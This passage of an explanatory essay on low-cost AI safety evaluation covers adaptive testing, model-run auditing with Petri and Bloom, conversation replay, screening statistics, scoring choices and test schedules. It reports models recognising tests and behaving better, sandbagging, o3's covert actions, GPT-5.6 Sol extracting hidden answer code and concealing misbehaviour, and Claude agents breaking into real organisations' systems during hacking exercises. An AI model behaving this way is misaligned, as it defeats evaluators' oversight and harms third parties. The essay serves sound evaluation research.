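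Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Results on individual steps were more informative, because the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is a good reason to give partial credit in inexpensive tests too.

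The 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, not counting the staff or the laboratory. They began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. By October 2025, Anthropic was publishing test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer errors, and caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

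Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which had suggested that they might help beginners a lot. But in the laboratory, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which a benchmark alone could not have shown. UK AISI uses human studies to learn what level of capability should cause concern, and then tracks that level with automated tests. A long trial can therefore remain useful after its models are out of date, as long as someone also runs the inexpensive tests on those models.

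### Asking fewer questions

One way to make a benchmark cheaper is to skip the questions whose outcome is nearly certain. Examiners do this for people with computerised adaptive tests, which choose harder questions for someone who is doing well. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the method to AI, using a formula from educational testing called the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

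P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. In a safety test, a "correct" answer is a safe one, so θ measures how safely the model behaves.

Fisher information measures how much a model's answer to a question tells us about its ability. In this formula, it equals a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. Suppose a model has an ability of 0. A question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 provides 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information. If the difficulty is 3, the model has about a 0.2% chance of answering correctly, and the question provides about 0.01 units because the result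 is nearly certain in advance. If the difficulty is 0 but the discrimination is 0.5, the question provides about 0.06 units.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 11 units of information, which evaluators could get from 12 of the sharp, well-matched questions or 178 of the blunt ones. In an adaptive test, evaluators therefore start with a mid-range estimate of the model's ability and repeatedly ask the most informative question available, revising the estimate after each answer. They stop when the standard error is small enough or they run out of budget.

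In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated models' ability on HellaSwag, a test of reasoning about everyday situations, with an average of 41 questions instead of 5,600. Their estimates closely matched those from the full set. Their standard method includes a parameter for the chance that a weak model gets a question right by luck. Without that parameter, the tests often had to be much longer.

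These savings require first estimating the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the answers of many earlier models, and Li and colleagues used more than 3,000. The resulting ability estimates are also less accurate for newer models, the ones that matter in an early evaluation. On a set of science questions, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 when Li and colleagues prepared the test with models released before May 2024 and used it on later ones.

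Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. They scored how closely a short test's ranking of ten models matched the full benchmark's ranking, with 1 meaning exactly the same order. The table shows how many questions adaptive testing took to first reach 0.9. It never reached 0.9 on SafetyBench, so the table shows the number of questions at which they stopped.

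| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions used | Agreement with adaptive choice | Agreement with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

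Choosing questions at random did slightly better than the adaptive method on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random questions were enough to reach 0.9. Since a random sample needs no preparation, a developer should probably try one first. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the adaptive method mainly for benchmarks that people will use repeatedly, or where each answer is expensive to obtain or judge.

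An evaluator of dangerous behaviour also needs to know more than how models rank, because a test could rank ten models perfectly when all ten are unsafe. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, but six questions can test only a few of them and would miss a new weakness in any other. Spagliardi and colleagues concede that safety may not be a single trait. Adaptive testing seems best suited to tracking one broad, familiar skill across checkpoints, where evaluators would otherwise repeat thousands of nearly identical questions.

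### Using models as testers

Fixed questions are a poor way to find out whether a chatbot gives in after ten minutes of argument. That takes a long conversation, which until recently a person had to hold or write software to simulate. Petri uses two other models instead. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an "auditor" model plays the user, inventing documents and tools as needed. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or encouraging delusions. The patient who thinks his doctor is poisoning him comes from one of Petri's sample scenarios.

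According to Anthropic, researchers can use Petri to test an idea about a model's behaviour in minutes. In the initial demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. A developer with a single concern would need far less testing. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents a version that lets users run only some of the scenarios and score only some of the behaviours.

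Petri is good at finding unexpected behaviour. Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bloom* that a researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios, holds the conversations and scores each one from 1 to 10. They count a score of 7 or more as a case of the behaviour. They tested 16 models for four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy". Designing, refining and generating all four tests took only a few days, although the tests required 19,200 conversations, 300 for each behaviour in each model.

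Automated judges are fairly accurate, at least for obvious cases. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and agreed with people most consistently about very high and very low scores. They also tested whether Bloom could tell normal models from models instructed to behave oddly, and it could for nine of the ten odd behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as much as the instructed one.

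The choice of auditor, the model that conducts the test conversations, affects the result. One of the odd behaviours was growing peppier during a conversation. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the altered model scored only about one point above the normal one, but with other auditors the gap was around six points. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own developer. Evaluators therefore need to use the same auditor and judge for every version they compare, and should trust changes in the score more than its absolute level.

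Petri's auditor had to improve before it was useful. Early versions asked leading questions, set up obviously artificial situations or stopped after one refusal. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic recommends checking the judge against a small set of transcripts that people have read before starting a large run.

### Replaying past conversations

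A developer with an existing product can test a new model on conversations that real people have already had, instead of inventing scenarios. The developer removes names and other private details from a stored conversation and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply to the same messages, and a judge compares it with the old one. Each conversation needs only one new reply, so the test requires less computing than simulating a conversation of several turns. The messages are also realistic, because real users misspell words and leave out context in ways that invented users often don't.

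The replay works properly for only one reply. If the old model agreed that the doctor was a poisoner and the new one disagrees, the patient's next stored message no longer fits the conversation. To continue, the developer has to use a model to play the patient, as Petri does.

The choice of conversations can also bias the results. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, so the developer would need to search for relevant conversations. If it picks those in which the old model failed, a new model could look like an improvement when it is no better. Models' answers vary between attempts, so some of those failures happened by chance, and even the old model would do better on a second attempt. The developer can avoid this bias by running both models afresh on the selected conversations.

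Replay works much better for testing everyday behaviour than new skills. People rarely asked an older model for things it obviously couldn't do, so its records contain few requests that would reveal a sudden gain in hacking ability. Outside evaluators usually lack such records and would need the developer to share them, which raises privacy problems even with the names removed.

### The chatbot example in numbers

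Suppose the chatbot's developer wants to compare the version customers use now with two possible replacements. The replacements are identical except that only one was trained on users' thumbs-up ratings. The developer writes 50 scenarios in which a user holds a false belief and runs each one five times on all three versions, which produces 250 conversations per version and 750 in total. A conversation counts as a failure if the judge gives it 7 or more out of 10 for reinforcing the belief. The results below are invented.

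The current version fails in 10 conversations (4%), the candidate without ratings in 11 (4.4%) and the candidate with ratings in 25 (10%). To see whether the rise from 4% to 10% could be chance, the developer calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 250 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 250) ≈ 0.0227

The rise of 0.06 is about 2.6 times as large. If the conversations were independent and the two versions were equally good, a gap that big would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

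But the conversations are not independent, because each scenario appears five times. In the extreme case, a version that fails a scenario once fails it every time, so the four extra runs of each scenario would add no information. The current version's 10 failures would then come from two scenarios and the candidate's 25 from five. With 50 scenarios, two failures against five is weak evidence of a difference between the versions.

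Real models fall in between. Gupta and colleagues also ran 50 scenarios five times each. Some scenarios consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently did not, while those with middling scores could produce it in one run and not in another. Repeating runs therefore helps to show how unstable the borderline scenarios are, but adds little for the rest.

A standard correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (5 − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. The value of r is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

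| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent conversations per version | Rise from 4% to 10%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 139 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.2 |

The developer can recover some of the lost precision by comparing the versions scenario by scenario, since some scenarios are difficult for every version. A better design would use 250 different scenarios once each. Having a model write five variants of each of the 50 scenarios would help less, because variants of one scenario also tend to have similar results.

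If the rule was to look more closely after a rise of five points, it applies to the candidate with ratings. A rise of 1.5 standard errors would be too little evidence to abandon the candidate, but it is enough to justify reading the failed conversations and writing some new scenarios. The other candidate's result also gives the developer a reason to examine the ratings first.

The cost of the conversations depends on their length, because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose the models, including the simulated user and the judge, read 20,000 tokens and write 4,000 for each conversation. For 750 conversations, that is 15 million tokens read and 3 million written. Prices vary between models and change often, but at an assumed $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the total would be $75 + $75 = $150.

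Staff time would cost more than running the models. If one employee spends three days writing and checking scenarios and a fourth day reading 100 transcripts, at an assumed $100 an hour, the labour costs $3,200. Even if the models were ten times as expensive, running them would cost $1,500, less than half as much as the labour. Replacing the repeats with 250 different scenarios would not change the cost of running the models, but someone would have to check five times as many scenarios.

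## What would an inexpensive evaluation miss?

An inexpensive evaluation can miss a danger if testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, if the model recognises the test, or if the problem appears only in a long conversation. Other harms depend on how people use a model over months, which no quick test can show. Evaluators can reduce these gaps but not eliminate them, so developers also need reports of what goes wrong after release.

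### What screening saves and what it misses

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that evaluators check 20 models for 10 risks each. Of the 200 model-risk pairs, 10 are dangerous and 190 are harmless. The evaluators first give every pair a quick test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 27 pairs, of which 8 are dangerous and 19 are harmless. They then give the flagged pairs a thorough test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. This test flags about 8 pairs, about 7 of them dangerous. The evaluators therefore miss about 3 of the 10 dangerous pairs, 2 of them in the quick test.

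If the quick test uses 1 unit of resources per pair and the thorough test uses 15, the sequence uses 200 + 27 × 15 = 605 units. Running the thorough test on every pair would use 3,000 units and miss only one danger. It would also produce 9 or 10 false alarms instead of one, because evaluators would run the thorough test on 190 harmless pairs instead of 19.

The table adds two variations. In one, the evaluators lower the quick test's alert threshold, which raises its sensitivity to 90% and its false-alarm rate to 30%. In the other, poor elicitation reduces its sensitivity to 50%.

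| Approach | Pairs given the thorough test | Dangers found | Dangers missed | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test for every pair | 200 | 9 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Quick test first | 27 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 605 |
| Quick test first, lower alert threshold | 66 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1,190 |
| Quick test first, poor elicitation | 24 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 560 |

Poor elicitation makes the process slightly cheaper, so nobody would notice the problem by looking at the budget. Missing 3 dangers in 10 may be acceptable when the danger is a chatbot's flattery, which the developer can correct overnight. That miss rate is hard to defend for help with biological weapons, where a developer would do better to give every model the thorough test.

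The evaluators can also give the thorough test to a random sample of the 173 pairs that the quick test cleared. Checking 20 of them uses 300 units and will usually find nothing, since only 2 of the 173 are dangerous. But over many rounds, these checks show how much the quick test misses.

The example assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd wording causes errors in both, more than one of the 19 false alarms will remain. If a model detects that both are tests, it may pass both, and giving every pair the thorough test would not help.

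*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar screen that Anthropic uses on real conversations. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction and assesses whether the conversation is potentially harmful. With Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss.

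If 1,000 conversations in a million deserved a flag, the screen would catch 780 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers didn't bring the skill out. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that the capabilities companies report are substantially, and sometimes massively, weaker than the true ones. This is one commentator's judgement, and it is hard to check because companies mostly don't show outsiders how they elicit capabilities.

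The number of attempts alone can greatly change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model solves each of 50 hacking tasks in 10% of its attempts. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 5 of them. With ten attempts, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so it will solve about 33. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying for free, and the lower one to someone whose every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

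Comparing a new model with its predecessor only partly corrects for testing with basic tools. The new model may gain more from good tools than the old one did, and the comparison would then understate the improvement.

Besides putting more work into elicitation, testers can set the alert threshold low enough to allow for capabilities they failed to elicit. If a month of expert work typically raises a model's score by 20 points, the threshold for a one-day test should be at least 20 points below the level that would cause concern.

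### Small models and checkpoints

Elicitation cannot bring out a skill that a model does not yet have. A developer who tests small models or early checkpoints has to infer what the finished model will do, and the inference is often poor. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes as models grow. It found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases, and apparently minor changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Most of the cases involved ordinary language tasks, so the figure may be different for dangerous skills.

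Companies that train the largest models have the same worry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

Some sudden changes come from how evaluators measure a skill. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a model has the same chance of completing each one. If that chance is 50%, the model completes the whole attack about 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator who scores only complete attacks will see almost no successes and then a sharp rise. Scoring each step would show steady progress that the evaluator could extrapolate from, although this won't help if the model has to learn a step that smaller models cannot do at all.

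Frequent testing of checkpoints creates a different problem if developers use the results to guide training. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist raised this problem after reading Anthropic's account of how it tested Claude 4. If a developer runs the same tests on many checkpoints and keeps adjusting the training until the model passes most of them, the released model will pass most of the tests whether or not it is safe.

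Chance alone can produce this result. Suppose five checkpoints are equally dangerous and each has a 20% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The developer can guard against this by setting aside some tests to run only on the finished model.

Finding no problems in a checkpoint is weak evidence of safety, so the developer needs to repeat the test on the finished model.

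### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and this awareness made covert actions less likely. The researchers could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement.

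Newer models have the same problem. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic found that in some scenarios its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may do this more often than its researchers can detect. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, whether or not a person told it to.

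A clean result is reassuring only if the test would probably have found the problem. Redwood Research makes this argument about tests for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in use, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of misbehaving models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, because models often recognise the test, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

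Bad behaviour in a test can be partly good news. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that it did so openly enough for the developer to catch. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a hacking exercise in January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had internet access by mistake. The model found an outside organisation's computer, took it for part of the exercise and broke in. Only 1% of the passages in its reasoning considered that the owner might be an unrelated third party. Making tests more realistic could worsen this confusion, so evaluators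 also have to make sure the model cannot reach real systems.

Making tests more realistic is still the most direct remedy for models that behave well only in tests. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from records of real work inside the company and supports them with realistic computer systems. Replaying real conversations has a similar effect for a chatbot. Evaluators can also compare how a model behaves in tests and in monitored use, since a large difference would suggest that it treats the two differently.

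Training a copy of the model to perform as well as possible makes it harder for the model to hide skills by deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging. OpenAI used this method before it published its open-weight models. None of these methods is certain to work, and Anthropic concedes that its measures of how often models recognise tests are imperfect.

### Long conversations

The cheapest safety tests send a model one message and score one reply. But people often get harmful information out of a model by asking for a little more each time. Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warn that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems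 harmless, but together they suggest that the user is planning a romance scam.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 leading models by Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Cisco attacked each model with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models' rankings differed between the two methods. For more than half of the models, the share of attacks that succeeded differed by at least 15 percentage points between the methods. Some models did much worse in conversations and others did better, so a single-message score can overstate or understate how well a model resists attacks in conversation.

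A single-message test can miss how a model responds to delusions during a conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that models could correctly criticise a delusional claim on its own but affirmed the same claim during a conversation. Instructions to be honest produced some disagreement, which faded within a few messages. The experiment was small and mostly used one model. If the pattern is general, a chatbot could pass a one-question test about the patient who thinks his doctor is poisoning him, yet agree with him later in a conversation.

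Evaluators may not always need a long conversation to find such failures. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to 15 models' correct answers about climate change. Every model reversed a significant share of those answers, and most of these reversals came at the first objection. A two-message test would have caught those at little extra expense.

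Testing slower escalation requires a second model to play the user. Anthropic recommends judging the whole conversation and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. A developer with a small budget could run two-message tests on every version of a model and save longer conversations for risks where gradual pressure is likely.

### The effect of scoring

Scoring can change a result as much as the choice of task can. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, so the estimate depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that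 involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both. When METR left out the cheating, it lost all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term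 trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

In a test of dangerous skills, it is unsatisfactory to count cheating simply as success or simply as failure. A model that breaks into the testing software to find an answer has not shown that it can do the programming task, so counting this as success overstates its programming ability. But the break-in takes some hacking skill, which is hidden if it counts only as failure. Evaluators could report cheating separately and publish the score both ways. They can also close loopholes in the tasks and check how much the instructions affect cheating, since METR believes instructions can influence how often models cheat.

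A badly chosen measure can also make a harmful model look safe. A chatbot that refuses every message about suicide would score perfectly if evaluators counted only refusals, but it would fail a person who needs support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

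### Harm that appears only in use

Even a carefully scored test of a model misses most of what happens to its users. Weidinger and colleagues divide safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what the system produces, the human interaction layer covers its effects on its users, and the systemic layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

A capability test can show whether the chatbot agrees with the patient who thinks his doctor is poisoning him. A study of human interaction would examine whether people in his position become more certain of their belief and act on it. At the systemic level, researchers might ask whether people who use such chatbots trust doctors less, and whether more of them refuse treatment.

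Inexpensive tests mostly cover capability. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. Testing has expanded since then, but at least in biology, developers still rely heavily on capability tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined developers' published biology tests and found that automatically scored questions made up about 40% of them at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Models soon score so well on these questions that the tests stop distinguishing between them, and it is unclear what the scores imply about the real risk.

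Some effects take time or a large number of users to appear. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating a message made it more persuasive, up to a point, and a hypothesis that heavy technology use causes isolation that is visible only between sessions. A change too small to detect in one person may still matter across a whole population. Rare failures are also hard to find in advance. If a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 250 conversations has about a 0.25% chance of including such a failure. With 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

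The problem grows when models work with other software and with one another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford University researcher Anka Reuel says that moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents, adds many sources of variation to the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to use a test to learn much about behaviour outside the test setting.

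Developers can partly address this with small studies of real users and gradual releases, but they also need a system for reporting incidents. Medicine combines the two approaches. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Safety of medicines* (2025), the agency evaluates medicines before approval and continues to monitor them once they are on the market.

Incident reports can also lead other companies to look for the same problem. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review existing records of its own hacking evaluations. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. It did not disclose the January incident with Opus 4.6 until September.

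A useful incident report would record the model version, the safeguards in place, what the user or agent did, and how the harm happened. Reports should also cover near misses, because these can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Evaluators can then turn each confirmed incident into a test for later models. Reports from developers and users would also be a better basis for measuring harm than news stories, which agreed poorly with official records of self-driving car collisions.

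Reporting covers only harm that somebody notices and links to a model. Automated monitoring can find some of the rest, and Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Gradual effects on trust, loneliness or work may never produce an individual incident, so researchers need surveys to detect them.

### False alarms

Most of these remedies involve testing more things or lowering the alert threshold, which finds more dangers but also produces more false alarms. In the example with 200 pairs, thorough tests of the 19 falsely flagged pairs use 285 of the 605 units. False alarms do more harm when a developer delays or restricts a useful model because of the quick test alone.

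False alarms can also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. There is little direct evidence of this for AI, but researchers have studied it for natural disasters.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas of the United States using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The share of false warnings mattered about as much as how early warnings came. Forecasters who warn earlier could therefore lose the benefit if they also issue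 more false alarms.

Other research suggests people can be more forgiving of false alarms. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter studied coastal residents of North and South Carolina who received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the same summer. Many saw the first order as a false alarm, but this had little influence on whether they evacuated for the second hurricane. However, these residents could follow the forecasts and understand why officials had been cautious, whereas few people can judge whether an AI company's warning was reasonable.

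Warnings may work better if they include how likely the event is. In an experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice, then made the decision themselves. They followed the advice less when it included many false alarms, but moderate changes in the number of false alarms made little difference. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

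AI evaluators could do the same if they keep records of how often their past flags were correct. In the example, a flag from the quick test means about a 30% chance of real danger, and if the thorough test also flags the system, that chance rises to about 88%.

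## When and how often should evaluations be run?

Developers should run quick tests at several kinds of trigger point, because each kind misses changes that another would catch. The less often they test, the lower the alarm level should be. If a dangerous skill doubles every four months and a developer needs 16 weeks to respond, the alarm should come when a model reaches about half the dangerous level, or about a third if the developer tests only every three months.

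### Five kinds of trigger point

| Basis for the schedule | Example of a rule | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Test every three months | Outsiders can easily check it | A sudden gain just after a test |
| Training compute | Test whenever effective compute has grown fourfold | Follows the size of training runs | Gains from better tools or longer running time |
| Benchmark result | Test in depth if a coding score rises by ten points | Responds to measured ability | Skills outside the benchmark, and any gain once models score near 100% |
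| Stage of development | Test before internal use and before release | Comes before a decision that people can still change | Changes within a long stage |
| Tools or users | Test before giving the model internet access | Covers changes that leave the model itself as it was | Tools that outsiders build after release |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A rule that requires evaluation each time effective compute grows by a set multiple can leave long gaps between evaluations. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, it would double in 3.6 months, quadruple in 7.2 months and grow sixfold in 9.3 months.

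A model can also improve without further training. UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear and which tasks they can solve. A customer who pays for longer runs may get abilities that the developer never saw, and rules based on training compute would not require another test.

Benchmark results are most useful to evaluators who can't test everything. In its first year, UK AISI focused on systems likely to match or exceed the general ability of the best existing ones.

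The stage at which a model is tested matters more now that companies use their models internally before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the model had first been tested at the announcement, any risks from internal use would have gone untested for at least those six weeks.

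Government bodies have begun to treat even earlier stages as trigger points. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published its view of best practice for developing advanced AI, which reflects a concern that risks now emerge during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. Four days later, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these practices include a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, none of which should start until the organisation's leaders are satisfied. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good reason to count the start of an evaluation as a trigger point too.

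A developer can combine the rules and test at whichever trigger comes first. Suppose a company tests at the start of every quarter and connects its model to the internet on 2 February. Under the calendar rule alone, the model would run online for nearly two months before anyone tested it with internet access. A second rule requiring a test whenever the model gets a new tool would avoid that delay with one extra test.

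### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union has written this combination into a code that companies can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to an AI Act website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

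A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "lighter-touch" evaluations from full assessments. Developers run the lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses when it runs, or its "affordances", such as access to tools. The lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, the developer broadens or deepens the assessment, or starts a full one.

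A full assessment is due, at a minimum, before the model goes on the market and again when certain changes require an updated model report. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for these evaluations, for most risks and methods. Developers can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

The Code sets no interval for the lighter tests. Each company chooses its own trigger points, then describes and justifies them in a document it sends to the EU's AI Office. This flexibility is sensible when companies develop models differently, but a company could choose triggers that rarely occur and still have a plausible justification.

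Two other provisions affect the schedule. Companies have to estimate, as a range of dates or as probabilities, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They also have to leave a safety margin for errors in testing, safeguards that people get around, and gains in capability after the assessment. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework in which the margin depends on how uncertain the results are.

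The Code also lets developers do less evaluation when a new model differs little from one already assessed. A developer can skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would. This saves a lot of work on small updates, but it makes the choice of benchmarks very important.

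### What the companies promise

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' safety policies cover when and how often to test. The first versions of these policies gave specific numbers. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from later improvements. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training.

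The companies later loosened these schedules. In November 2025, Anthropic still required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it had lengthened the other interval to six months of fine-tuning (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one built around Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months.

OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for testing when the company plans to release an advanced model, when an internal agent is substantially more capable than earlier ones, and when an existing model's conditions of use change significantly. In 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its figures for how often to test and described tests with an alert threshold, meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

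The companies had a fair reason to abandon the compute multiples, since training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. But the multiples were easy to check. If a company promises to test after every doubling of compute, an auditor with access to its records can tell whether it missed a test. If the company only promises to test when conditions change "significantly", it decides for itself which changes count.

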